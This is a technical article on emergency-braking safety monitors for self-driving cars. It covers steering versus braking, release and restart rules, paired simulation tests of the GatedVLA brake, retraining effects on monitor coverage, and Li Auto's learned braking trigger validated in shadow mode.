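A second channel helps only if it does not share the first one's error. When both channels missed the same object, the car hit it in every run, whether it used the two-channel Safety Shell or the simple monitor. A third channel prevented these collisions, but the researchers had deliberately left it free of the fault. The simulated channels also predicted other road users' movements accurately unless the test introduced an error. On a real car, each extra channel is another complex driving system that the team must build, test and keep independent of the others.

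### Steering instead of stopping

Steering becomes more attractive as speed rises. At a speed of *c*, braking with a deceleration of *a* requires *c* / (2*a*) seconds of warning. Moving sideways by *y* metres at a lateral acceleration of *a*ₗ takes √(2*y* / *a*ₗ) seconds, whatever the forward speed. With braking at 7.5 m/s², a sideways movement of 2 metres and a lateral acceleration of 5 m/s², both require 0.9 seconds at 48 km/h. At 100 km/h, braking requires 1.9 seconds and steering still requires 0.9. The steering times exclude the time the car needs to begin turning and to straighten up afterwards.

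*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) compares evasive steering with emergency stops in a simulated T-junction where a lorry blocks the main road. The simulations covered car speeds from 30 to 72 km/h and times to collision from 0.25 to 2.95 seconds, all on a dry road. Across 1,165 combinations, steering avoided 81% of collisions and emergency stops avoided 45%. The average impact speed was about 9 km/h with steering and 19 km/h with braking. Above about 56 km/h, emergency stops avoided no collisions, while steering still avoided about 35% at 72 km/h.

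The limit of 56 km/h applies only to that simulation. By the team's stopping formula, a car at 72 km/h needs about one second to stop on that road surface, and some of the faster encounters allowed more time. The percentages give every combination of speed and warning time equal weight, although some are much rarer in traffic. With 0.7 seconds or less to the collision, no response succeeded in more than 27% of cases. In eight further tests with different passage widths, steering around the lorry always failed when the passage was narrow.

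The main objection to steering is that doing it safely requires much more information than braking. To brake for an obstacle, the monitor has to establish that something solid is in the car's path. To steer around it, the monitor must also find free space beside it, confirm that no traffic is approaching that space from ahead or behind, locate the road edge, and estimate the grip. Arab and colleagues assume that perception provides the information the manoeuvre needs. Their planner searches for a path by trying many random manoeuvres, which is harder to verify than a braking command.

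Mistakes are also more dangerous when the override swerves than when it brakes. Arab and colleagues list hazards including swerving for an obstacle that does not exist, which can cause a loss of control or a rear-end crash, and ending the manoeuvre before the car has cleared the obstacle. A false swerve into an occupied lane can cause a head-on collision, whereas a false stop mainly endangers the car and those behind it.

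For a monitor that must stay simple, these objections outweigh the simulated advantage. A team can still gain some of the benefit by braking along a better path. When the second channel in *The Safety Shell* detected an object late, the car braked while following that channel's path around it. This resulted in fewer collisions than braking along the original path, and the monitor only had to check paths that the channels had already planned. The case for full evasive steering is stronger for vehicles on fast roads, but their developers then need evidence for the perception and control that steering requires, as well as for the brake.

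### Brief corrections to the policy

A small correction made early can avoid the need for an emergency response. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, divide the situations a car can be in into three groups. In feasible situations, the original policy would avoid a collision indefinitely. In recoverable ones, it would eventually crash, but a correction can still bring the car back to a feasible situation. In the rest, no correction can do so.

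One of their examples is a policy that keeps the car centred only when it is already near the middle of the lane. If something pushes the car farther out, the policy steers it away from the centre. The car may still be far from any obstacle, so a time-to-collision trigger would not fire. A correction steers it back towards the middle, where the policy can resume.

The edited command is the original command plus a correction, which a gate switches on or off:

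edited command = original command + *g* × correction

The gate opens (*g* = 1) when the car enters a recoverable situation and closes (*g* = 0) when the car returns to a feasible one. Otherwise, the gate stays as it is. While the gate is closed, the policy drives exactly as before. Guan and Li train the correction to return the car to a feasible situation as quickly as possible.

In closed-loop simulations of 1,708 nuPlan scenarios, the method reduced safety incidents by 48% and largely preserved the policy's driving performance. In theory, it guarantees safety for every disturbance that leaves the car in a feasible or recoverable situation, but the guarantee does not strictly hold in practice because neural networks estimate which situations those are and produce the corrections. The method is therefore better suited to reducing the number of emergencies than to replacing an independent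 brake.

### When to let go

A monitor that releases the brake as soon as its trigger value drops can do so much too early. Suppose the car approaches a stationary obstacle at 50 km/h and the brake fires at 40 metres, when the required deceleration reaches 3 m/s². After half a second of full braking, the car is travelling at 37 km/h with 34 metres to go, and the required deceleration has fallen to 1.9 m/s². If the monitor releases the brake now and the policy has still not detected the obstacle, the car accelerates at, say, 1.5 m/s², and the brake fires again after 0.6 seconds.

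Setting a lower threshold for release than for braking reduces such switching, but in this example the brakes would have released within the half second even with a release threshold of 2 m/s². The braking had reduced the danger without correcting the policy's error, so the monitor should check what the policy plans to do next as well as the current distance and speed.

*The Safety Shell* combines both ideas. The arbiter activates the emergency response when a path leaves 0.4 seconds or less for safe intervention, but returns control only to a channel whose path leaves at least 1.9 seconds. A policy that plans to move off and drive through the obstacle does not meet this condition. Guan and Li's condition is stricter, since their gate closes only if the policy is expected to stay safe from then on. It is also harder to check, because it requires predicting the policy's future behaviour.

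### Plans made before the stop

The policy may resume with an outdated plan. Suppose it had planned 2.5 seconds ahead at 50 km/h, a distance of 35 metres. Full braking stops the car after 13 metres, and the remaining 22 metres of the plan may lead straight through the obstacle. If the car's controller resumes following the plan's waypoints, it may accelerate hard to catch up with them.

When the override begins, the software should delete the old plan, and it should reject any plan based on sensor data from before the car stopped. The monitor should then check the whole new path against the obstacles it has detected itself, because a single gentle throttle command can pass a check even if the path ends in a collision. The controller must also start from the car's actual speed. If it has been adding up the difference between planned and actual speed during the stop, it should reset that total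 before moving off.

A new plan can still depend on the car's earlier motion. Alpamayo-1.5, the policy that Cercola and colleagues tested, based its plans mainly on the car's past speed. After an emergency stop, such a policy might stay stopped on a clear road simply because the car has been stationary. A team should test for this as well as for dangerous acceleration.

A low speed limit after release lets the monitor stop the car again within a short distance. At 5 km/h, a car with a brake delay of 0.2 seconds and full braking at 7.5 m/s² stops within about 40 centimetres. The monitor can lift the limit once the car is past the obstacle or several consecutive plans have passed the check.

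### Repeated braking

Late or uncertain measurements can make an override switch on and off even when the policy behaves consistently. Cano Córdoba tested another shield in CARLA on a car approaching a junction at the same time as another vehicle, with sensor delays of up to 1.5 seconds. The shield assumed the worst that the other driver could have done since the last measurement. With longer delays it intervened earlier and for longer, and it often switched on and off during a single approach because the assumed worst case repeatedly did not happen. It prevented every collision in the tests, but on a road the driver behind would have to react to another sudden change of speed with each cycle.

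A minimum time before release reduces this switching, but the same delay must never apply to braking. The arbiter in *The Safety Shell* waits at least two seconds before switching channels based only on preference, but it can switch for safety at any time.

If the brake keeps firing for the same obstacle, waiting longer is unlikely to help. The monitor could count these interventions and, after, say, the third, hand control to another planner or keep the car stopped and request help. *The Safety Shell* proposes a related rule that makes a channel less preferred each time its path comes close to danger, but the researchers switched this rule off in their tests because the scenarios were too short.

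### Restarting a stopped car

A stopped driverless car needs rules for three cases. If the obstacle moves away, the car can restart by itself once a new plan passes the monitor's check. If the obstacle is real and stays, the car needs a path around it. If the monitor keeps detecting an obstacle that isn't there, no path through that spot will pass the check, and the car may be unable to move.

*The Safety Shell* acknowledges that its car could get stuck this way. It suggests giving less weight to an object that other channels do not detect, or having a remote operator assess the situation while the car stands still, but leaves both for future work. Discounting the object automatically is risky because the monitor is there to detect what the other channels miss.

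A remote operator can independently judge whether an obstacle is real, but permitting the car to ignore it disables part of the brake. The "trust me" signal that Koopman, Kane and Black warn about is just as dangerous if it comes from a person looking at a blurred or delayed image. The permission should therefore cover one object at one location, expire after a short time, and allow only walking pace. The monitor should still brake for everything else. The operator also needs to see the area behind and beside the car, since someone may have stepped close to it while it was stopped. If the connection fails or the operator cannot tell whether the obstacle is real, the car has to wait until someone reaches it.

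## Testing the same policy with and without the brake

After choosing a trigger, a response and a release rule, a team can test them together by driving the same scenes with the same policy, once with the brake connected and once without. The starting position, weather, traffic and software stay the same, so any difference in outcome comes from the brake or from chance. Ferreira and colleagues describe how such a test measures both added safety and lost availability.

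Statisticians call this a paired test because it compares each scene with and without the brake. Comparing scene by scene reveals collisions caused by the brake, which can be missed in the totals. If the number of scenes with a collision falls from 35 to 12, the brake may have prevented 23 collisions and caused none, or prevented 26 and caused 3.

For every run, the team should record the collisions the car caused, crashes from behind, the distance covered and any other failure. If the team counted only collisions with other vehicles, it could miss failures such as the spins that Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Lao Siji*. These occurred in AlpaSim, the simulator for which Hiratsuka and colleagues built their brake. When a plan demanded more deceleration than the brakes could deliver, the simulator's controller steered to keep to the plan, and the car spun in 32 of 433 scenes.

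### Replay and closed-loop tests

Open-loop replay is the least laborious way to compare settings. The team records the policy driving without the brake, stores what the monitor's sensors detected, and calculates when the brake would have triggered under each setting. It can test many settings on the same recordings without running new simulations.

However, the recorded car does not slow down when the brake fires in replay. Replay can show that the brake would have fired 1.2 seconds before a collision, but not whether the car would have stopped in time, whether the driver behind would have hit it, or what the policy would have done next. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) gives a similar reason for testing in closed loop: a small planning error changes what the car later observes and therefore the risks it meets.

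Replay also cannot show whether the car resumes an outdated plan after braking, because the recorded car never falls behind its plan. Hiratsuka and colleagues' policy, GatedVLA, makes a new plan only every half second, so they made the car hold its speed for a tenth of a second after each brake release and then request a new plan.

Closed-loop tests also have a weakness, because the two runs diverge after the first intervention. A car that stops needlessly for ten seconds may reach the next crossing after the pedestrian it would have hit has gone. Comparing the collision totals then counts this as a collision the brake prevented, even though the car avoided it by luck.

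Researchers can isolate the effect of a single intervention by copying the simulated world at the moment the brake fires, then continuing once with the braking and once without it. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) used such copies to study how following drivers cope when the vehicle ahead brakes. Measuring the combined effect of all the interventions on a trip still requires tests of whole scenes.

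### Tuning the GatedVLA brake on recordings

Hiratsuka and colleagues used both methods. Their recordings of GatedVLA driving 150 scenes without the brake contained 41 front collisions and 62 incident-free runs.

Their initial setting used a wide corridor and a threshold of 2 m/s². It braked at least one second before impact in 38 of the 41 front collisions (93%), but it also braked in 29 of the 46 incident-free runs they sampled (63%). The deployed setting, with a narrower corridor and a threshold of 3 m/s², braked that early in 29 of the 41 collisions (71%) and braked in 19 of the 62 incident-free runs (31%).

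The team therefore gave up 9 early detections to halve the share of harmless runs with false braking. The deployed setting fired between half a second and one second before impact in another 3 collisions, so some of the 9 were detected late rather than missed. Braking that late can still reduce the impact speed.

### The closed-loop results

The team then drove the same 150 scenes with the brake connected. They ran the whole set twice in each configuration, on different graphics hardware.

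| | First runs, without brake | First runs, with brake | Second runs, without brake | Second runs, with brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes with an at-fault collision | 35 | 12 | 33 | 10 |
| Scenes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind | 15 | 25 | 15 | 23 |
| Scenes in which the car left the road | 22 | 27 | 23 | 31 |
| Scenes in which the car strayed more than 4 m from the recorded path | 12 | 11 | 8 | 13 |
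| Scenes with full marks | 65 | 70 | 68 | 72 |
| Average progress | 0.737 | 0.737 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Average score | 0.499 | 0.607 | 0.534 | 0.591 |

With the brake, the average number of scenes with an at-fault collision fell from 34 to 11, and the average score rose from 0.517 to 0.599. The fall in collisions is close to the replay result. In the first runs, 26 of the 35 at-fault collisions (74%) disappeared, while in the recordings the brake caught 71% of front collisions early.

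The next table compares the outcome of each scene in the first runs without the brake and with it. "Lateral failure" means that the car left the road or strayed too far from the recorded path.

| Outcome without the brake | Lateral failure | At-fault collision | Hit from behind | Too little progress | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral failure (34) | 28 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| At-fault collision (35) | 4 | 9 | 11 | 2 | 9 |
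| Hit from behind (15) | 2 | 0 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Too little progress (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Full marks (65) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 56 |

Of the 35 scenes that had an at-fault collision without the brake, 11 ended in a crash from behind once the brake was on, and another 4 ended in a lateral failure. Only 11 (31%) finished without any crash or lateral failure. Coverage is therefore 74% when counting only at-fault collisions, but only 43% when crashes from behind count too.

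Most of the new rear-end crashes happened in scenes where the policy had caused a collision without the brake. Only 2 happened in scenes that the car had completed with full marks without it. In this test, rear-end crashes were mainly a side effect of braking for real hazards, so reducing false interventions would not prevent most of them, but braking earlier and more gently might.

Over both sets of runs, the brake lowered the median impact speed of the remaining front collisions only from 39 to 33 km/h. In one scene, though, it slowed the car from 33 to less than 3 km/h before contact, and the scene still scored zero. Two other collisions in the first runs involved vehicles coming from the side or from behind on the left, where a brake that monitors the planned path cannot help much.

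Average progress barely changed, but the distance gained by preventing crashes may have offset the distance lost to false braking. A team has to report progress for the harmless scenes alone to separate the two effects.

### How certain the improvement is

Hiratsuka and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of the average score difference by resampling. They drew 150 scenes at random from the original 150, allowing repeats, recalculated the difference, and repeated both steps 10,000 times. The measured gain was 0.082, and the middle 95% of the recalculated values ran from 0.023 to 0.143. The second runs alone gave a gain of 0.057 with an interval from −0.024 to 0.137, which includes zero, so they would not have established an improvement.

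A sign test, which counts how many scenes improved or worsened but ignores by how much, gave a weaker result. Across both sets of runs, the score rose in 41 scenes and fell in 28, a split that chance would produce fairly often (p = 0.15). The average rose more clearly because the gains tended to be larger than the losses. They were larger because a scene that goes from a collision to the full score gains one point.

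The evidence for fewer at-fault collisions is much stronger. In the first runs, 26 scenes had an at-fault collision only without the brake, and 3 had one only with it. If the brake made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 65,000 tests. For crashes from behind, 14 scenes had one only with the brake and 4 only without it. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

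The test was too small to detect small differences in score. A version of the brake that ran its detector five times a second instead of ten scored 0.009 lower, with an interval from −0.065 to 0.044. Halving the width of that interval would require about four times as many scenes.

These intervals do not account for the team having tuned the thresholds on recordings of the same 150 scenes. The team had also inspected the false braking in those recordings and narrowed the corridor to reduce it. Hiratsuka and colleagues acknowledge that the gains may be smaller in new scenes. The curated set they drew from contained 441 scenes, which left 291 for an independent check.

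### New failures and longer survival

The three scenes that went from full marks to an at-fault collision are 4.6% of the 65, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 13%. Either the brake or variation between runs could explain these collisions. In the first runs, 14 scenes scored lower with the brake than without it, but 16 scored lower when the team repeated the runs without the brake. The number of worsened scenes is therefore no evidence that the brake did harm. Only repeating the three scenes many times with and without the brake could show whether it caused their collisions.

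The brake can also appear to cause failures that it merely allows to happen. If it prevents a crash after five seconds, the car drives on and the policy has more time to make a different mistake, such as leaving the road after twelve. This explains at least part of the rise in lateral failures, from an average of 32.5 scenes to 41.

In the first runs, 4 of the 35 scenes that had an at-fault collision without the brake became lateral failures with it, which fits this explanation. Another 4 lateral failures occurred in scenes that the car had completed without the brake, so they need a different explanation, such as random variation. The brake rarely seems to have directly caused the car to leave the road. Of the 27 scenes in which the car left the road with the brake on, 19 had ended the same way without it, and only 3 involved hard braking in the three seconds before.

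Counting failures per kilometre instead of per scene reduces this distortion, because a car that survives longer also covers more distance. A team can also compare the two runs up to the first failure in either.

### Defects of simulator scores

A single score makes policies easy to rank, but it depends on the scoring rule as much as on the driving. AlpaSim does not give a scene zero when the car is hit from behind, so with the brake on, scenes with these crashes still earned about two thirds of the maximum score on average.

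The published breakdown of lost points allows the result to be recalculated under a stricter rule. If a crash from behind also reduced a scene's score to zero, the brake would raise the average score from 0.454 to 0.489. The gain would be 0.035 instead of 0.082, so more than half of the measured improvement depends on the more lenient scoring of crashes from behind.

The stricter rule is not necessarily correct, because the traffic was unrealistic. In this part of AlpaSim, other vehicles replay their recorded movements. A following vehicle keeps its recorded speed even if the car ahead stops, so it may hit a car that an attentive driver would have avoided. Gao and colleagues had the same problem when they made their car stop exactly where the human driver had, and for as long. The result did not clearly improve, partly because a replayed vehicle hits the car if the car sets off slightly late.

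Simulated drivers that react can create the opposite error. In a pilot run for *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk*, the following car used the default settings of the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for keeping a distance in traffic. No crashes occurred because the formula left very large gaps. The study then varied the drivers from timid to aggressive and recorded the smallest gap in each run as well as any contact.

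A team can use replayed traffic to find scenes in which braking might cause a rear-end crash, and then rerun those scenes with simulated drivers whose gaps and reaction times match measured traffic. It should also record the time from the start of braking to each impact, because a crash five seconds later probably results more from how the simulator models traffic than from the brake.

The cap on credit for progress favours cautious brakes too. A car earns full marks for covering 80% of the recorded distance, so it can lose a fifth of that distance to false braking without losing marks. This may be why only 14% of the scenes with full marks without the brake scored lower with it in the first closed-loop runs, even though the brake fired in 31% of the incident-free runs in replay.

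Collision scores are even easier to misread without a measure of progress. Gao and colleagues tested openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in another simulator, HUGSIM. Openpilot had the best collision score of the seven policies they compared, but it completed only 22% of its routes on average because it often stalled. An overcautious brake would also improve the collision score by keeping the car from making progress.

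Errors in the scoring software can also change the results. In October 2026, NVIDIA corrected a fault that had wrongly recorded some cars as straying from their path, and re-evaluated the existing entries. An earlier version contained scenes that produced violations even when the car followed the recorded path. Running the recorded human drive through the scoring software before testing the brake is a useful check, since any failure suggests a problem with the scenes or the scoring.

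### Retesting after retraining

The result of a paired test applies only to the version of the policy tested. The brake's coverage depends on which collisions the policy would cause, and retraining changes them. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) were the first to show that a better policy can make the complete car less safe.

A network learned to drive in the CARLA simulator by reinforcement learning, which rewards good driving, and was saved at five stages of training. The safety monitor was the same for all five versions. It tracked obstacles using lidar and ordinary geometric software, and braked if the car came too close to one for its speed.

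Each version drove 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points with four levels of traffic and four random variations. The team first ran every scenario without the monitor until the car crashed or reached its destination, and recorded every command. They then replayed the commands with the monitor running. If the original run had ended in a crash, they connected the brake two seconds before the impact and checked whether it prevented the collision. Any earlier alarm counted as false and did not slow the car.

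This procedure tests the monitor on exactly the collision that the network caused. If an early false alarm could slow the car, the car might never reach the hazard. However, the procedure also means that the brake cannot cause a crash, because it acts only when a collision is already about to happen and the run ends as soon as it succeeds. Terrosi and colleagues list rear-end crashes after hard braking among the effects they left for later work.

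The table compares two of the five versions in scenarios with twice the usual number of vehicles.

| | Earlier network | Later network | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the brake | 0.69 | 0.51 | −26% |
| Coverage | 0.75 | 0.60 | |
| Crashes per km that the brake prevents | 0.52 | 0.31 | −41% |
| Crashes per km with the brake | 0.173 | 0.204 | +18% |

The crash rate with the brake is the network's own crash rate multiplied by the share that the brake misses:

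crashes with the brake = crashes without it × (1 − coverage)

With the brake, the crash rate is 0.69 × 0.25 = 0.173 for the earlier network and 0.51 × 0.40 = 0.204 for the later one. The network's own crash rate fell to 0.74 times its earlier value, but the share of crashes the brake missed rose by a factor of 1.6, so the crash rate with the brake rose by a factor of 0.74 × 1.6 = 1.18. To be as safe as before, the car with the later network would have needed a coverage of at least 1 − 0.173/0.51, or about 0.66.

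Coverage can fall without making the car less safe. If retraining had removed only collisions that the brake would have prevented anyway, coverage would have fallen to 0.66 and the car would have been as safe as before. In this test, however, the later network also caused more collisions that the brake could not prevent, 0.204 per kilometre instead of 0.173. A team should therefore look at the crash rate with the brake on, and use coverage to explain why that rate changed.

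The two versions showed the same pattern at the other traffic levels, where the crash rate with the brake rose by 4% to 14%. The average across all four levels rose from 0.154 to 0.174 crashes per kilometre. Multiplying the later network's crash rate by the earlier network's missed share would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

The monitor's false-alarm rate also changed with the network. In doubled vehicle traffic, the monitor raised false alarms on 0.4% of frames with the first version of the network and 0.8% with the last, although the monitor itself had not changed. The false-alarm rate therefore also needs to be measured again after retraining.

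The fall in coverage is much better established than the 18% rise in crashes. Each version drove 600 scenarios per traffic level, and a run could contain only one crash, so the 18% is based on at most 150 missed crashes for the earlier network and 240 for the later one. Even at those maximums, and treating the crashes as independent, the true change could be between a 4% fall and a 45% rise. Crashes rose at all four traffic levels, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though the levels shared the same starting points and routes.

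With the brake on, the last version was still safer than the first at every traffic level. All five networks drove very poorly, and even the best crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres in the easiest traffic. Terrosi and colleagues do not claim that such reversals are common in real cars, but their result shows that a team cannot assume they never happen when arguing that a car is safe. They conclude that the team has to test the network and the monitor together after every change to the network.

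### A speed layer on three versions of one policy

In a recent study with a different result, Gao and colleagues retrained the openpilot network and tested three versions in 433 AlpaSim scenes, with and without a rule-based layer that controls the car's speed. The layer keeps the network's planned path but limits the speed on bends and behind other vehicles. It works continuously, so it is not an emergency brake, but the test is paired in the same way.

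| Version of the policy | Score without the layer | Score with the layer | Gain | Share of lost points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original openpilot | 0.245 | 0.377 | 0.132 | 17% |
| Retrained on human driving | 0.466 | 0.766 | 0.300 | 56% |
| Retrained further in simulation | 0.785 | 0.908 | 0.122 | 57% |

The gain more than doubled and then fell, although the layer stayed the same. The last column divides the gain by the points the policy lost without the layer. By that measure, the layer's effectiveness rose after the first retraining and then stayed about the same.

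A likely reason is that retraining mainly taught the policy to stay on the road and follow its route. With the layer on, lateral failures fell from 132 scenes to 56 and then to about 16. A speed limit prevents few lateral failures, so removing them leaves a larger share of failures that the layer can prevent. By contrast, in the study by Terrosi and colleagues, the remaining failures were harder for the monitor. It is difficult to predict from a policy's own crash rate whether the failures that remain in a new project will be easier or harder for the safety layer to handle.

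When the team switched off the rule for vehicles ahead and two minor rules written for the competition, at-fault front collisions rose from 15 scenes to 76. Removing only the two minor rules had no clear effect on the score, so the rule for vehicles ahead seems to prevent about 80% of these collisions. Two features of the design complicate this figure. The layer is not an independent monitor, because it uses the policy's estimates of the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead. The team had also collected most of the policy's simulated training drives with the layer on. Without the rule, the car drove at different speeds than in those drives, which may have caused some of the 76 collisions.

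### Policies trained with the brake on

The argument for training with the override active is that the policy learns to drive the system it will be part of. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) makes this case for reinforcement learning with a safety filter, the kind of override described earlier for cruise control. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) reports that robot policies trained and deployed with the same filter learn to avoid unnecessary overrides. For a car, that would mean fewer false interventions.

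The filter need not limit what the policy can learn, though this is a common worry. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that the filtered policy can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. The proof concerns performance with the filter on.

A policy trained with a safety filter can be extremely dangerous without it. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained simulated robots with a filter and a standard learning method. When they removed the filter, the robots collided in 98% of test episodes. During training, the filter had replaced many different unsafe commands with the same safe one, so the policy was never trained on the consequences of those commands and learned to overvalue them. The filter had also kept the robots out of near-collisions,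 so the training data contained few examples of how to escape from one.

The team solved this by training the policy only on the commands the robots had actually carried out. They also generated artificial near-collisions and taught the policy what the filter would do in each. The policies that acted on what each robot could sense nearby completed 1,800 test episodes without a filter and had no collisions. Two variants that received the full scene collided in 7% to 8% of episodes in the most crowded setting.

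A policy trained with the brake on can come to depend on it, which distorts a paired test. If the policy crashes in 98% of runs with the brake off and in 1% with it on, coverage (the share of crashes the brake prevents) is 99%. But many of those crashes may result from unsafe driving the policy learned because the brake was there. A policy trained without the brake might crash in only 5% of runs with it off. Testing both policies with the brake on and off separates the effect of training with the brake from the effect of the brake itself. Switching the brake off on the policy trained with it also shows what would happen if the monitor failed on the road.

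Developers can also use the interventions as training data. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) retrained a network on the commands that a backup controller gave whenever it took over. Running alone from the same 1,000 starting positions, the network reached a state requiring the backup in 100 runs before retraining and 8 runs afterwards. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a driving policy that learned from interventions by a separately trained expert policy and then handled the same scenarios without help.

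This kind of training reduces how often the car needs its brake, but it may also lower coverage. The policy learns from successful interventions, so the collisions most likely to disappear are those the brake already prevented. Terrosi and colleagues asked whether training on a monitor's alarms would worsen the loss of coverage. Answering that question requires testing the brake on the hazards that remain after retraining, such as the 8 remaining runs in *Neural Simplex Architecture*.

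### What a test report must state

A reader can judge a paired test only if the report contains the following:

- The versions of the policy, monitor, simulator and scoring software, and whether the policy trained with the brake on.
- How the team chose the scenes, how many kilometres and hours they cover, and whether anyone used them to set the thresholds.
- Whether other vehicles react to the car. If they do, the report should give their following distances, reaction times and braking strength.
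- A table of each scene's outcome with and without the brake, like the one for GatedVLA above, with a description of every scene that failed only with the brake on.
- The crash rate per kilometre in both configurations, next to the coverage. After retraining, the report should repeat the figures for the previous version.
- Crashes from behind as a separate count, with the impact speed and the time since braking began.
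- The impact speeds of the collisions that remained.
- The number of harmless scenes in which the brake fired, and the progress lost in those scenes alone.
- Which collisions no brake could have prevented, and how the team identified them. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) counts a collision as unavoidable if no constant braking up to 8 m/s² along the recorded path would prevent it within four seconds. The rule does not depend on the policy, so every version faces the same list.
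- The number of repeats, the uncertainty of each main result, and how many scenes changed their outcome when the team repeated them without changing anything.
- The full formula for any combined score, including what it ignores and where it stops giving credit.

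## Measuring false braking on public roads

Only driving on real roads can establish how often an emergency brake will trigger needlessly in ordinary traffic, because simulated tests measure its performance in chosen scenes. A team can measure this rate safely by first running the monitor with the brakes disconnected, then having experts review every trigger, then connecting the brakes on a few vehicles, and finally comparing accident rates across the fleet.

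### From shadow mode to a connected brake

In shadow mode, the monitor runs on real vehicles and logs every moment at which it would have braked, but it cannot operate the brakes. Because the car drives on after each trigger, the log shows whether a collision followed. If a learned policy is driving, the team can use that outcome to tell false interventions from justified ones, which would be impossible if the monitor actually braked. The team also can't observe the policy's outcome if a safety driver takes over just after the trigger, so it has to simulate what the policy would have done.

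Like open-loop replay, shadow mode cannot show what the braking would have caused.

Two experts should then independently review the recording of each trigger. They can identify false interventions this way but not missed hazards, because they see only the moments when the monitor fired. To find missed hazards, the team also has to search the recordings for collisions, near misses and takeovers that happened without a trigger.

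If a monitor runs for *n* hours without a false trigger, its true false-trigger rate is below 3/*n* per hour with 95% confidence. Showing that a monitor meets NVIDIA's illustrative target of one high-speed ghost brake per 10,000 hours would therefore take 30,000 hours without one, or 1.2 million kilometres at an average of 40 km/h. One false trigger during the test raises the requirement to about 47,000 hours.

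Limited activation is the first stage in which the team can observe how drivers behind the car react. Crashes will be too rare to measure with only a small number of vehicles, so the team should measure how close the following vehicle came and how hard it had to brake. In the last stage, the team compares accidents per kilometre with and without the new brake. Choosing at random which cars receive the software first would make the two groups comparable.

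### How Li Auto trained a learned trigger

Wang and colleagues at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto went through most of this sequence with what they believe is the first learned emergency-braking trigger in mass production. Their cars have human drivers. The trigger is a neural network that receives the positions, speeds, accelerations and headings of the car and the road users around it over the last 60 frames, about three seconds. It outputs a probability that the car should brake, and the system brakes if this probability exceeds a threshold.

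The network works with objects that the car's perception software has already detected and tracked. To serve as an independent monitor for a learned policy, it would need a separate source of tracks.

Labelled examples of dangerous situations are expensive, so the team had only 10,000 recorded events. They cut these into about a million short windows and marked a fifth of the windows as moments to brake. Ordinary driving by Li Auto's customers supplied up to a billion more windows without labels.

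To use the unlabelled windows, the team trained two networks together. A "teacher" network estimated whether the car should brake in each unlabelled window, and a "student" network learned from those estimates. The team then tested the student on the labelled windows and adjusted the teacher so that its estimates would improve the student's results.

This loop can train the student to brake unnecessarily. Dangerous moments are common in the labelled data but very rare in ordinary driving, so the teacher tends to label harmless scenes as dangerous. Training passes these mistakes on to the student, and the feedback can reinforce them. Borderline situations add to the problem because reviewers disagree about when the car should have braked.

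Wang and colleagues made two changes. First, they trained a network on the labelled windows alone, identified about 70,000 that it still got wrong, and moved these to the unlabelled pool without their labels. Second, if the teacher was more than 90% confident that the car should brake but the time to collision exceeded 10 seconds, they excluded that estimate from the student's training and penalized the teacher.

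### Safety and comfort scores

The team compared triggers in 2,000 recorded accidents and 6,000 harmless scenes chosen because they might provoke false braking. The simulated car follows the recording until the trigger fires and then brakes, while other road users repeat their recorded movements. Apart from safeguards that keep each fraction between 0 and 1, the two scores are:

Safety = 100 × average of (1 − *C* × *v*_col / *v*₀)

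Comfort = 100 × average of (1 − *T* × (*v*₀ − *v*_min) / *v*₀)

*C* is 1 if the car collides and 0 otherwise, and *T* is 1 if the brake fires and 0 otherwise. *v*₀ is the speed when the brake first fires, *v*_col is the speed at impact, and *v*_min is the lowest speed after the brake first fires. A false activation that slows the car from 50 to 40 km/h scores 80 for comfort, and one that stops the car scores 0.

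The table shows the results when every method that used unlabelled data had 100 million windows.

| Trigger | Safety | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Li Auto's rule-based brake | 47.51 | 96.23 |
| Network trained on labelled data only | 47.90 | 92.70 |
| Self-training (learning from its own estimates) | 58.77 | 89.23 |
| Noisy Student (an established teacher-student method) | 62.39 | 85.73 |
| Teacher and student with feedback, no corrections | 62.43 | 81.72 |
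| Full method | 67.80 | 97.67 |

The established ways of using unlabelled data improved safety but also made false braking more frequent or more severe. The brake trained with uncorrected feedback scored 15 points higher on safety than the rule-based brake, but it lost almost five times as much speed in harmless scenes (18.28 points compared with 3.77). A team that looked only at the accident scenes would have missed this loss of speed and chosen a much worse brake than it realised.

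The full method improved both scores, but some of the corrections were enough to recover most of the comfort. Moving the ambiguous windows into the unlabelled pool was enough to raise the comfort score from 81.72 to 95.85, and the time-to-collision check on the student's training data alone raised it to 96.38. As the unlabelled data grew from 1 million to 1 billion windows, safety rose steadily and comfort stayed high.

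The comfort score does not give the number of false activations. The rule-based brake's loss of 3.77 points could mean complete stops in 226 of the 6,000 scenes or a halving of speed in 452. A team also cannot convert the score into stops per hour, because the scenes are much more misleading than average driving. Neither formula includes rear-end crashes that follow a false activation, and the replayed traffic could not have shown them realistically.

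### Ten million kilometres in shadow mode, then a billion

The version trained on a billion windows then ran in customers' cars, in shadow mode for the first 10 million kilometres. Experts double-checked every trigger from that period and counted more than 100 justified triggers for each false one. The fleet of several hundred thousand cars drove more than a billion kilometres with the brakes connected. Wang and colleagues report 35% more distance between accidents than with the rule-based brake alone, or 26% fewer accidents per kilometre (1 − 1/1.35).

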